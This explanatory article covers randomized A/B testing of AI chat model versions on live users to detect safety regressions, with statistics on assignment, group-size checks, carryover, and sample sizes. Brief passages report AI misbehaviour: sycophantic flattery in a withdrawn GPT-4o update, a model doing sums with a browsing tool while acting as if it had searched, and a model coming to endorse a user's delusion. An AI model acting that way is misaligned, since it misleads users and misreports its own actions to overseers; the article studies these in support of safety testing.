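# Testing AI model versions on live users: randomized comparison for safety regressions, and the question of consent

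## What it means to compare two AI model versions on live users

An A/B test randomly splits live users between two versions of a product at the same time and compares outcomes. Web companies have long used these tests to choose page layouts and button colours. Companies that run AI chat services use them to help decide whether a new model should replace the old one, a decision they face often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

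Suppose a chat service has version A in use and version B ready. The company's software randomly picks two groups, each with 2 percent of users. It sends the first group's messages to B and keeps the second on A, along with everyone else. The first group is called the treatment arm of the experiment, and the second is the control arm. Nobody in either arm gets a notice, and the product's name on the screen stays the same. After two weeks the company compares the arms. It might count bad ratings, users who came back the next day, or conversations about suicide in which the model gave an answer that breaks the company's own rules. If the treatment arm did worse by more than chance would explain, B is the likely cause, and the company can keep A.

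### What counts as a version

A model version here means everything that determines the answers a user gets. It includes the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions the company places ahead of the user's message. It also includes settings such as reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before it answers, and the surrounding software that stores the conversation or filters the output.

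A change to any of these can matter as much as new weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a run of complaints about the company's coding agent in March and April 2026 to three changes, none of them a change of weights:

- Engineers lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium.
- A bug in a piece of memory-saving software deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, once a session had sat idle for more than an hour.
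- A new line in the system prompt told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. One evaluation later showed a 3 percent drop from changes of this kind to the prompt.

Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API saw none of these problems. The problems affected quality, not safety, but a prompt line that makes a model worse at code could just as easily make it curt with someone in distress. Brendan Burns of Microsoft says in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models* (2025) that new prompts need the same careful release as new models.

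Different versions of a model can share a product name. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (a system card is a developer's published account of a model's safety tests) compares two versions of GPT-5, dated 15 August and 3 October. On a set of mental health conversations, where 1 is a perfect score, the August version scored 0.273 and the October version 0.926. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers the safety of an October update to two models that kept their names. Two versions can also be in use at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, reports that people using the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, stayed on the July version.

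The same card shows why a comparison must also hold the settings and software constant. OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting, because most use happens at that setting, so the scores may not hold for a subscriber who chooses a higher one. It also ran them without the filters that surround the model in the live product. In these tests, the new Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on disallowed sexual content (0.914 against 0.970). OpenAI added an extra filter to stop graphic erotic text from reaching users. Whether the version got less safe in this respect therefore depends on whether "version" means the bare model or the model with its filter, which is what people use in ChatGPT.

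### What a safety regression is, and where to look for one

A safety regression occurs when a new version produces a given harmful behaviour or outcome more often than the version it replaces. The definition depends on frequency because a chat model can answer the same question differently each time, and nearly every version will sometimes give a bad answer. Burns points out that a release of this kind rarely gives a clear signal that it is working or broken. Some answers get better and some get worse, so only a count over many conversations can show whether the change made the model worse overall.

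The comparison also depends on what is measured, and the most direct measure is what the model writes. A person or another model reads the answers and marks those that break a rule, such as a rule against giving instructions for self-harm. This is quick, but it doesn't measure harm itself. A user may ignore a bad answer, and an answer can do harm without breaking any written rule.

One can instead measure what users do next, such as whether they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which of two side-by-side answers they prefer, whether they write more, and whether they come back the next day. Companies already collect these signals, so using them adds little cost, but they are hard to interpret as evidence about safety. Someone who returns every night may be getting good help or may be growing dependent. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that a company that chooses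 updates by A/B test will end up selecting for models that keep users, even if it doesn't intend to. User approval is no more reliable as a guide to safety. People who tried OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o in a small A/B test seemed to like it, but the company soon withdrew it for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

A comparison can also measure how users fare later, such as whether the person who described chest pain saw a doctor, whether the low mood lifted, or whether the debt got worse. The other measurements are proxies for this later harm, which is the hardest to measure because a company's records mostly end when the user closes the app. Somebody usually has to ask users what happened after that.

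A version can do worse on one of these measurements and as well or better on another, so calling B "less safe" means little without saying which measurement.

### The checks around a release

The live test is one check in a series. Companies differ in the details, but a full sequence looks roughly like this.

| Stage | Who gets the new version's answers | What it can pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Graders only | Failures on prompts that someone thought to include |
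| Expert testing | Staff and outside testers | Odd behaviour, and ways around the safeguards |
| Replay of past traffic | Graders only | How often a failure occurs in ordinary conversations |
| Small A/B test | A small random share of users | Differences in answers and in users' reactions |
| Staged rollout | A growing share of users | Problems too rare for the small test |
| Monitoring | All users | Problems that need full scale or a long time to appear |

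Offline evaluation means running a version on a fixed set of prompts, without showing the answers to live users. In 2025, OpenAI described its own sets as covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, with separate safety evaluations that could block a launch. Those safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release. Expert testing partly fills these gaps. Experienced staff talk with the model at length and judge whether it feels right, and for the most capable models or risky new products, "red teams" attack the model to find out what it can be made to do.

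Neither stage gives the rate of a failure in ordinary use, because the prompts are unusual by design. Replay is an attempt to supply that rate without exposing anyone. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out OpenAI's procedure:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations, stripped of identifying details.
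2. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest, including the old model's reply.
3. Have the new model write the next reply, which the original user never sees.
4. Let an automated grader label the replies, and take the share of bad ones as a forecast of the rate after release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) checked such forecasts against what happened after release, for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and with about 1.3 million conversations. The typical forecast was within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate, but some were much further off. The worst for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browsing tool to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as many.

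Better engineering may shrink errors like that one, which came mostly from differences between the replay software and the live product. Two other limits are more fundamental. OpenAI estimates that its replays cannot measure a behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A replay also produces only one reply, which no user reads, so it can measure what the model writes next but not whether the user argues, gives in, comes back or comes to harm.

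That requires real people to receive the answers, and the small A/B test is normally the first time members of the public do. If the results look good, the company begins a staged rollout, gradually raising the share of users on the new version and checking the results at each stage. After that, it monitors the version in general use and can go back to the old one if a problem appears.

Simulated conversations and tests on live users do not always give the same results. Before the August 2026 release of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI ran the model through long simulated conversations in which another program played a difficult user. In the self-harm conversations, the share of replies that complied with policy fell from 0.967 for the previous model to 0.901, a statistically significant drop. Violations therefore rose from about 3 replies in 100 to about 10. Yet in what the company calls "online experimentation",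 it saw no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model and committed to investigating the discrepancy.

The difference between the simulated and live results has at least two possible explanations. The simulated users may have pushed the model into situations that rarely arise in real use, in which case the live result is the better guide to what most people will encounter. Or the live test may have included too few conversations about self-harm to detect a real difference. OpenAI gave no sample size or margin of error for the live result, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

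### Why assign users at random, and at the same time

If a company skips the experiment, moves everybody to B and compares this month with last month, other things that changed between the months may also affect the results.

Take some harmful outcome, and let the rate of harm be the number of conversations per 100,000 in which it occurs. A before-and-after comparison yields B's rate in December minus A's rate in November. That difference is the sum of two parts:

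(B in December − A in December) + (A in December − A in November)

The term in the first brackets is the effect of the new version, and the term in the second is drift, the change that would have happened even if the model had stayed the same. Once every user is on B, there are no December figures for A, so the two terms cannot be separated. Drift can change the size of the apparent effect or reverse its sign. Suppose the rate was 40 in November under A and is 50 in December under B. B looks worse, but if more lonely people write to the service in December, the rate under A might have reached 55, in which case B has made things better.

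This kind of drift comes from the season, the news, new features that attract new uses, and a changing mix of users. Williams and colleagues compared how much misbehaviour rates moved while a single model was in service with how much they changed from one model to the next. For the median category, rates moved more within one model's service, but for the categories that varied most, they changed more between models. Some of the movement within a model's service came from OpenAI's edits to the system prompt rather than from drift among users, but such edits distort before-and-after figures too. Anthropic had a related difficulty with its three overlapping changes. Each affected different users on a different schedule, and at first the complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback.

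Running both versions at once removes the drift, since a holiday or a news story reaches both arms, but the two groups of users must also be comparable. In the August 2026 update, people on ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans got one new default, while those on the Plus and Pro plans got the updated Sol. Comparing these groups would mean comparing two sorts of customer as well as two models. A preview for early users has the same weakness. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview ahead of general release, and unless a company picks preview users at random, they are likely to differ from everyone else. In a staged rollout, the users still waiting are a proper control arm if the company draws each new batch at random, but not if it goes country by country.

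Each user would have an outcome under version A and an outcome under B, but nobody can observe both. Random assignment makes the two arms alike on average in age, mood, reasons for writing and everything the company never recorded. The average outcome in the treatment arm therefore estimates what would happen if everyone had B, and the average in the control arm does the same for A. The difference between these averages estimates the effect of the version, with a random error that shrinks as the arms grow.

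### How this differs from testing a button colour

All of this reasoning also applies to a web shop comparing a green button with a blue one. A safety test of model versions differs in two ways.

A test for a safety regression measures harm to users, whereas an online shop's test counts clicks. It can only find a difference between the versions if some of the users in it are harmed. This raises the matter of informed consent, which is agreement to take part in a specific study after hearing its purpose and risks. Accepting a service's general terms is not consent in this sense. Joining an early-access programme, such as the opt-in "alpha" phase that OpenAI planned in 2025 for users who wanted to give feedback before a launch, is not consent either unless the company also explains what it is studying and what could go wrong.

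Users' knowledge of the version can also change the result. People who know they have the new model may trust it more, test it harder or complain sooner, and what they write affects the model's replies. Researchers guard against this by blinding, which means keeping users, graders or analysts from knowing which version produced an answer.

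## Assigning users to versions and checking that the assignment worked

To run a randomized comparison of two versions, a chat service must assign each user to one version and keep them on it. If it randomized each message separately, the same person could get version A on Monday and version B on Tuesday. It could randomize each user once and store the result, but its servers would then have to search a list of millions of users before each reply. Large web companies avoid the list by computing the version from the user's identifier every time. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system at the shopping company Wish, whose servers handle hundreds of thousands of these requests per second.

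### From identifier to arm

The method rests on a hash function, which turns a piece of text into a number. The same text always gives the same number, but changing a single character changes the number in a way that looks random. Assignment takes four steps:

1. Join the user's identifier to a seed, a piece of text that belongs to this experiment alone.
2. Hash the joined text.
3. Divide the resulting number by the number of buckets and keep the remainder. The remainder is the user's bucket.
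4. Look up which arm owns that bucket.

Suppose a company divides its users into 1,000 buckets, each holding about 0.1 percent of them. It assigns buckets 0 to 19 to the control arm and buckets 20 to 39 to the treatment arm, so each arm has about 2 percent of users. Everyone else stays on version A outside the experiment. When a user with the identifier "user-4821" writes a message, the software joins the identifier to the seed "december-model" and hashes the result. Say the hash is 7,403,118,027 (an invented value, and real ones are usually longer). Dividing by 1,000 leaves a remainder of 27, which puts the user in bucket 27, part of the treatment arm, so they get version B.

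If the same person writes next week from another device, the calculation gives 27 again. This is called consistent bucketing. It needs no stored table of users, only the seed and a short list of the buckets assigned to each arm.

The seed matters as soon as a company runs a second experiment. Without one, user-4821 would fall into bucket 27 every time. The same people, those in buckets 20 to 39, would be the first to get each new version, and any harm or habit left over from one experiment would carry over into the treatment arm of the next. A new seed reshuffles all users among the buckets. Microsoft gives the example of two simultaneous tests, one of the order of search results and one of the page design. Users are split equally among the four combinations of arms, so both arms of each test contain the same mix of users from the other test's arms.

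Sometimes a company wants two experiments to share a seed. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how eBay gives experiments that could clash the same seed but different buckets, so that no user is in both. A chat company could do the same with a new model and a new safety filter if it did not want any user to get both.

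### Enlarging an arm

Suppose the first days go well and the company wants to expand each arm to 5 percent of users. If it redraws the list, with buckets 0 to 49 for control and 50 to 99 for treatment, everyone in buckets 20 to 39 moves from version B back to version A mid-experiment. It should keep the existing assignments and assign unused buckets, for example 40 to 69 to control and 70 to 99 to treatment.

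The system at Wish can add users to an experiment without moving existing participants between arms, because it derives two numbers from one hash. For example, if the hash leaves a remainder between 0 and 9,999, written with four digits, the first two digits decide whether the user is in the experiment and the last two decide the arm. With 4 percent of users exposed, only those whose first two digits are 00 to 03 take part. Raising exposure to 10 percent adds those with 04 to 09.

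The two arms should also grow together. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) discusses a website that gives a new feature to 25 percent of users, then 50, then 75, while users' interest in the site differs between weekdays and weekends. Adding up the results over the whole period can then give a wrong answer, even though the assignment was random on every single day. Here is how that could look with harmful conversations, when A and B are in fact equally safe:

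| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 (quiet) | 300 in 750,000 conversations | 100 in 250,000 |
| Week 2 (after distressing news) | 200 in 250,000 | 600 in 750,000 |
| Both weeks | 500 in 1,000,000 | 700 in 1,000,000 |

Within each week the two rates are the same, 40 per 100,000 in the first and 80 in the second. The totals make B look 40 percent worse because most of B's conversations were in the bad week. If the bad week had come first, B would have looked safer than it was. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, and Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, advise keeping the percentages fixed to avoid it. A company that has already changed them can compare the arms within each week and then average the weekly differences.

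### Whether the hash is random enough

A hash function is deterministic, so someone has to check that its output behaves as if it were random. The buckets must be equally full, and a user's bucket in one experiment must not help predict their bucket in another.

Wish's first assignment system used a hash function called FNV twice for each user, once to decide whether to include them in the experiment and once to pick the arm, and the two results were related. Li and colleagues checked how evenly users spread over 100 buckets with a chi-square test, which adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, scaled by the expected counts. Chance alone should give a value of about 99. The old system scored 107 with all users included, which is fine, but 62,628 with 10 percent included. Checking the system only on full traffic would have missed the fault, which matters because new models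 normally start on a small share of users.

The new system spread users evenly with each of the three hash functions the team tried, but with one of them, FNV, users' assignments in two experiments were related. In a test for this problem, where chance gives a value of about 1, the system scored 13,366 with FNV, 0.44 with MD5 and 0.31 with SpookyHash. So FNV can divide users into equal groups and still put too many of the same people together in experiment after experiment. If the users of a new model were also more likely than others to have a new memory feature, the company could blame the model for harm that came from the feature. The new system was also about four times as fast as the old one.

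*Randomization in Online Experiments* (Golyaev, 2018) compared hash functions on two large industry data sets. MD5 gave good results and SHA512 gave less impressive ones. The SHA512 result is surprising because the function is stronger for security purposes and its output should look random for any input. The cause might be chance or the way the long hash was converted to a bucket number. In either case, a company still needs to test a hash function on its own identifiers, even if the function has a good reputation.

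At eBay the check runs automatically while experiments are in progress. Nie and colleagues built it on a measure called the population stability index (PSI), which compares each bucket's observed share of users, *p*, with its expected share, *q*:

PSI = sum over all buckets of (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*)

On 306 past experiments with no known fault, the ordinary chi-square test raised 31 false alarms and the PSI test raised none. In a second set, small surpluses averaging 0.09 percent were added to some buckets in 33 experiments. The PSI test found 32 of these, and the version that eBay adopted found all 33, again without a false alarm.

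When *p* is close to *q*, the PSI is almost exactly the chi-square value divided by the number of users, and eBay's alarm formula then amounts to a chi-square test with a 50 percent higher threshold. The formula is a sensible choice for a platform with hundreds of experiments a day, but a chi-square test with a stricter cutoff should give about the same improvement.

The check soon found a fault in a 2021 eBay experiment. eBay had assigned buckets 0 to 19 to the two arms and left the rest unused, yet about 0.3 percent of the users in the arms belonged to unused buckets. The assignment software had worked correctly, but a tracking program recorded a different identifier from the one the software had hashed, and so attributed some people's behaviour to the wrong bucket.

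### A/A tests

An A/A test runs the whole experiment with the same version in both arms, so any difference in the results must come from chance or from a fault in the testing system. Kohavi and Longbotham note that at the usual 95 percent confidence level, about 5 percent of such comparisons should be statistically significant. A company that computes 200 measures in an A/A test should expect about ten false alarms, and should worry if it gets forty. Too few false alarms would mean that the error margins are too wide and that the system could miss real differences.

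Wish discovered its faulty hash this way. For a safety test, the A/A run should include the grader that labels conversations as harmful, because otherwise a difference in how it behaves for the two arms would go unnoticed. The run also shows how much the count of harmful conversations varies by chance, which helps decide how large the real test must be.

An A/A test cannot reveal a fault that appears only when the versions differ. For example, if version B is slower than A and impatient users leave before the software records them, the A/B test will be biased even though the A/A test showed no problem.

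### Sample ratio mismatch

The usual way to catch faults of this second kind is to count the users in each arm. A sample ratio mismatch (SRM) is a gap between planned and observed group sizes that is too large to be chance. Take a planned 50/50 split of 1,000,000 users in which 501,500 turn up in one arm and 498,500 in the other. The expected number is 500,000 in each, so

chi-square = 1,500²/500,000 + 1,500²/500,000 = 9

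A gap at least this large would arise by luck in about 3 experiments out of 1,000. The same calculation for other splits shows how much depends on the total:

| Users in each arm | Chi-square | Probability by chance | Below 0.0005? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 502 and 498 | 0.016 | 0.90 | No |
| 501,500 and 498,500 | 9 | 0.003 | No |
| 502,000 and 498,000 | 16 | 0.00006 | Yes |

The first and third rows have the same ratio, 50.2 to 49.8, but only the third is alarming. The last column uses the cutoff in Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*. The cutoff is strict because a company with thousands of experiments would otherwise have to investigate many false alarms. A browser add-on described in lukasvermeer.nl's *Frequently Asked Questions* used a cutoff of 0.01, which would flag the second row as well. At Microsoft, an experiment must pass the check before anyone sees its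 results. GitHub also runs the check in tests of its coding assistant Copilot.

Checking the split every day produces more false alarms, because each check is another chance for a random imbalance to trigger one. Nie and colleagues replaced eBay's daily test with a sequential one, which allows for repeated checks and ignores small gaps. On 519 long-running experiments, the share of alarms that were justified, meaning that the arms differed in size by more than 1 percent, rose from 28 to 95 percent. Both methods caught just under half of such gaps. Under the new test's formula and eBay's starting settings, a 50/50 experiment cannot trigger an alarm until an arm's share is more than half a percentage point off plan. The test would therefore accept a split of 502,000 to 498,000, which Microsoft would flag.

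Mismatches are common even at companies with long experience running tests. Microsoft found them in about 6 percent of its tests. At LinkedIn they used to occur in about 10 percent of "triggered" tests, which count only the users who reached the part of the product that changed.

Some causes of a mismatch in group sizes do little harm. lukasvermeer.nl's *Taxonomy Of Causes* mentions a bug that gave the control arm one bucket too few out of a thousand, which turned a 50/50 split into 49.9/50. The missing people were a random slice, so the comparison stayed fair. Microsoft's check would need about 12 million users to detect a mismatch this small. The dangerous causes are those in which the new version affects who gets counted.

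The best-known example comes from MSN, Microsoft's news site. A team increased the number of slides in a picture carousel on the home page from 12 to 16, expecting people to use it more. The results showed a clear drop in use, but the treatment arm also had fewer users than planned. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) traces both findings to MSN's bot filter, which treats a large number of different actions as one sign of a bot. Some real people used the longer carousel so much that the filter removed them from the data. After the team adjusted the filter, the mismatch disappeared and the results showed a large increase in use.

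At eBay the opposite error occurred. A new version slowed down the site in one country, so bots there performed fewer actions per minute, passed as human and enlarged the treatment arm by about 11 percent. The same could easily happen in a chat service if a new model reasons for longer and so responds more slowly. A model that people find hard to put down could also make its heaviest users look automated, and the test may then exclude some of the users who matter most for safety.

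A mismatch in group sizes can matter even when the results look unremarkable. In a real test reported by lukasvermeer.nl, 2.48 percent of 9,463 control users and 2.51 percent of 7,681 treatment users took the action the company wanted, so the new version seemed slightly better. But it also took about five seconds longer to load. If the roughly 1,800 people missing from the treatment group had left before it loaded, the new version's true rate was 2.04 percent, or 18 percent worse than the old one.

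The size of the gap does not indicate its cause. *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (2019), by Aleksander Fabijan and colleagues, draws on more than 25 products at four companies and compares a mismatch to a fever, which many illnesses can produce. A good first step is to count users at several points. In another eBay test, the arms were balanced at assignment but not among the users who reached the service. This pointed to the redirection between those two points, which failed for some users in the treatment arm.

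### When the missing users are the harmed ones

For a rare harm, passing the SRM check gives little reassurance. Suppose each arm has 500,000 users, and 350 are harmed under A and 420 under B, so harm is 20 percent more common under B. Suppose also that 100 of the people harmed under B close the app for good before the software records them as taking part.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
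| Users assigned | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Users harmed | 350 | 420 |
| Users recorded | 500,000 | 499,900 |
| Harmed users recorded | 350 | 320 |

The recorded figures make B look almost 9 percent safer than A. The chi-square value for 500,000 users against 499,900 is 0.01, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 92 percent of the time. About 3,500 people would have to be missing from B before Microsoft's check raised an alarm, which is over eight times as many as B harmed in total. The check is meant to detect faults that affect a noticeable share of all users, and a rare harm by definition affects too few.

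Whether users can go missing from the data like this depends on when the software makes its first record. In an experiment at Skype, phones stored call records, sent them in batches, and deleted the oldest when the store filled up. A new way of delivering notifications happened to keep the app running a few seconds longer, so more records got through and several call metrics changed. Dmitriev and colleagues found that only the measures based on Skype's own servers could be trusted. They recommend using server records wherever possible and otherwise measuring how many records are lost in each arm.

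A chat company has an advantage here, because each message must pass through its servers. It can record each user's arm at assignment, before the model replies, and use everyone recorded as the denominator. In the example, the record would list 500,000 users for B, 100 of them with no known outcome. If users later delete their accounts, the company can still keep the number of deleted accounts in each arm.

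Counting users from the moment of assignment shows how many outcomes are missing, but not what those outcomes were. B harmed 320 people if none of the missing users were harmed, and 420 if all of them were. Since A harmed 350, the data don't show which version is worse. The range would be much wider in a real service, because people stop using an app for many reasons. If 10,000 users in each arm leave, each count could be missing up to 10,000 harms, which makes the calculation useless.

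The company must find out what happened to users who left during the test. It can read their last stored conversations to see whether the model broke a rule just before they left. To learn whether they came to harm, it has to contact a random sample of them and ask, with equal effort in both arms. Some will not answer, and the most badly affected may be the least likely to. Follow-up is still better than the common shortcut of studying only people who stayed active for the whole test. Kohavi and Longbotham warn that this shortcut creates survivorship bias, and in a safety test it leaves out the users who had reason to quit.

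### Dividing by the wrong number

Even when every user is accounted for, a version can change the denominator of a harm rate. Suppose that A and B have equal numbers of users. Users of A have 1,000,000 conversations, 350 of them harmful, while users of B talk more and have 1,400,000, of which 420 are harmful. B looks safer per conversation (30 harmful per 100,000 against 35) but does more harm per person. MSN had a harmless form of this problem when it moved a block of links higher up its page. Clicks on the block rose by 74 percent, but the number of times people saw it rose by 200 percent, so the click rate fell by 40 percent. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend always reporting the numerator and denominator separately. For harm to users, the number of people assigned is the safest denominator, because the version cannot change it.

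Picking out a subgroup carries the same risk. An analyst might compare only the users who talked about suicide, since data from most other users provide no information about that danger. If version B more often brings up the subject or keeps people talking about it, B's subgroup will contain many people with milder troubles and its rate of harm will fall. In a test on Microsoft's search engine Bing, overall use of the site did not change, but use seemed to rise both among people who had seen a certain kind of link and among those who had not, because the new version had moved some people from one group to the other.

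Analysts should define subgroups using only what happened before the versions could differ. They can select users by their conversations before the test, or by the first message they send during it. A sample ratio mismatch (SRM) check on the subgroup adds some protection, but it is also weak when the subgroup is small.

### Assigning by user, conversation or request

A web shop normally assigns versions by user. A chat service could also assign them by conversation, or by each request for a reply, by hashing the identifier of that unit. It would then have far more units to compare.

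| Unit | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User | Harm that builds up or shows later | One person may have several accounts |
| Conversation | Rule-breaking within one conversation | Memory can carry one version's influence into the other's conversations |
| Request | Speed, errors, quality of single replies | Both versions write parts of the same conversation |

Assigning versions to units smaller than the user, such as single conversations, tends to hide cumulative harm. Suppose each conversation with B adds one point to a user's score on a scale of emotional dependence, conversations with A add nothing, and a typical user has four conversations. A user who gets only B ends up four points higher than one who gets only A. But if the test assigns each conversation separately and compares users' final scores by conversation, the users counted under B and those counted under A have, on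 average, the same mix of versions in their other three conversations. Their scores therefore differ by only one point, a quarter of the true effect.

*People and Cookies* (Coey and Bailey, 2016) proves a general version of this result for web browsers. A site that recognises people by cookies, the small files it leaves in a browser, may put someone's phone in one arm and their laptop in the other. If each exposure adds the same amount, the measured effect is too small by a factor equal to the number of cookies per person. Using Facebook advertising data, Coey and Bailey estimated that tests by cookie understated the effect about threefold and needed two to three times as many people to be as sensitive as tests by person. Chat services have the same problem with people who don't log in or who have separate accounts for work and home. In a safety test, this error is dangerous because it makes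 a harmful version look more like the old one.

Assigning by user also complicates the analysis, because one person's conversations are not independent pieces of evidence. An analyst who treats them as independent will be too confident in the results. Kohavi and Longbotham point to standard corrections, such as the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. Here the bootstrap should sample users, keeping all of each user's conversations together.

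### Memory and chat history

Keeping each user in one arm doesn't entirely separate the versions. Many chat services let a model read earlier conversations, or notes it saved from them, so a user's outcome can depend on what they received earlier. This is called a carryover effect. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) traces the first formal discussion of it to the statistician William Cochran in 1939.

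When a chat service switches a user from the old version (A) to the new one (B), A's replies remain in the history that B receives as input. If those replies were cautious, B may be cautious too, and its own tendencies may show only after weeks, when its own replies fill the history. Dmitriev and colleagues describe effects that grow over time in this way in systems that learn about their users, and others that fade as the novelty wears off. A two-week test can therefore understate a problem that needs a long shared history, such as a model gradually coming to endorse a user's delusion.

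Carryover also complicates the end of a test. If B turns out to be harmful and the company moves everyone back to A, A's input will still include text that B wrote, and A may continue the same behavior. The company should therefore keep counting harm by users' original assignment in the following weeks, so that harm among B's former users is still attributed to B's arm. It should also use a new seed for the next experiment, so that people with a history from B are spread over both new arms, where they add some noise but no bias.

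Having both versions start without memory or old conversations would avoid most of this and make the comparison of the models cleaner, but the product being tested would differ from the one people use.

### Shared workspaces

An ordinary A/B test assumes that one user's version does not affect another user. Kohavi and Longbotham list collaborative writing tools among the products where this assumption fails. In a shared workspace on a chat service, a user in the control arm may read, copy or continue an answer that B wrote for a colleague. If B gives bad advice on a contract, the harm can reach people in both arms, which shrinks the difference between the arms.

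The remedy is to hash the workspace identifier, so that all members of a workspace get the same version. This reduces the number of independent units. Ten thousand workspaces with 20 members each provide less information than 200,000 users assigned separately, and how much less depends on how alike the members of a workspace are. The test still needs a rule for people who belong to two workspaces, such as excluding those who belonged to both before it began.

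Versions can also affect each other through the machines they run on. Kohavi and Longbotham describe a new version that crashes a server it shares with the control version. The crash affects both groups of users equally, so the comparison shows no difference. A new model that uses up shared computing capacity could similarly slow down the old one.

### Routers and usage limits

Users assigned to B may not always get their replies from B. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the router ChatGPT used when that model launched in August 2025. It sent each query to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, based on factors such as the type and difficulty of the conversation. The company kept training the router on signals from users, including when they switched models. Users who reached their usage limit got a smaller "mini" model for their remaining queries. Software faults can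 have a similar effect. In 2025, a bug at Anthropic sent some requests to the wrong servers.

Dropping the replies that other models wrote undoes the randomization, because the people who reach a usage limit or trigger the router differ from the rest. Suppose the arms for versions A and B each have 490,000 light users, of whom 245 come to harm, and 10,000 heavy users, of whom 100 do. The total is 345 in each arm, so the versions are equally safe. But B costs more to run and has a lower usage limit, and all its heavy users end up on the mini model. If the analyst leaves them out, B has 245 harmed users in 490,000 (50 per 100,000) and A has 345 in 500,000 (69 per 100,000). B then looks more than a quarter safer, only because its highest-risk users were left out.

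Medical researchers analyse each patient as part of the group they were randomly assigned to, even if the patient stops taking the pills. This is called intention-to-treat analysis, and it works here too. Each user counts towards the arm the hash assigned them to, whichever model answered. In the example, both arms then have 345 harmed users, which is correct.

The comparison measures what happens to users when the company offers them B with its current router and limits. That is usually what the company needs to know to decide on release, but it is weaker evidence about the model itself. If B would raise the rate of harm by 20 percent when it wrote every reply, but it writes only 60 percent of the replies in its arm, the measured rise may be nearer 12 percent. A later change to the router could bring the rise up to the full 20 percent. A company should therefore report what share of replies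 in each arm came from the intended model, and repeat the comparison if that share changes much after release.

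## How many users it takes to detect a rare harm

Even if a company randomizes users perfectly, it can miss a real rise in harm. The two arms will differ a little by chance, and when a harm is rare, the company needs a great many users to distinguish a real difference from chance.

### Working out the size of the arms

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07 percent of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that this was equivalent to about 560,000 people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no newer rate.

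The 0.07 percent includes people who would have been ill without a chatbot, so it is not a rate of harm. The calculations below treat it as one purely for illustration. Suppose that 0.07 percent of users come to harm under the old version, A, and 0.084 percent under the new version, B, a relative rise of 20 percent. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of users needed:

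n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)²

- *n* is the number of users in each arm.
- *a* and *b* are the shares of users harmed under A and B, here 0.0007 and 0.00084.
- *z₁* depends on how often the company will accept a false alarm. It is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the usual 5 percent level.
- *z₂* depends on the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. It is 0.84 for 80 percent power.

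The first factor comes to 7.85, and the answer is about 616,000 users per arm. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small rises are very expensive to detect:

| Rise in harm | Users per arm | Extra people harmed in B's arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2,350,000 | 165 |
| 20 percent | 616,000 | 86 |
| 50 percent | 112,000 | 39 |
| 100 percent | 34,000 | 24 |

For ChatGPT, 616,000 people is less than 0.1% of weekly users. A service with a million users could not fill both arms, so it could detect only larger rises.

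Before the test starts, the company has to choose the size of the rise it wants to detect. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) explains that choosing too small an effect commits the company to a very long experiment, while choosing too large a one means the test will probably miss the real effect. A background rate like the one above makes the choice harder. If the model causes only a tenth of the cases, its contribution would have to triple, from 0.007 to 0.021 percent, before the total rose by 20 percent.

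### The cost in people

An arm of 616,000 users on B would contain about 517 harmed people. Under A the same users would have had about 431, so 86 people come to harm who would not have under the old version. If B is no worse than A, this number is zero, but the company doesn't know that beforehand. For a rare harm it is roughly

7.85 × (2 + r) / r

where *r* is the relative rise, 0.2 in this example. The underlying rate has dropped out. A rarer harm needs larger arms, but about the same number of people come to extra harm before the test can detect it.

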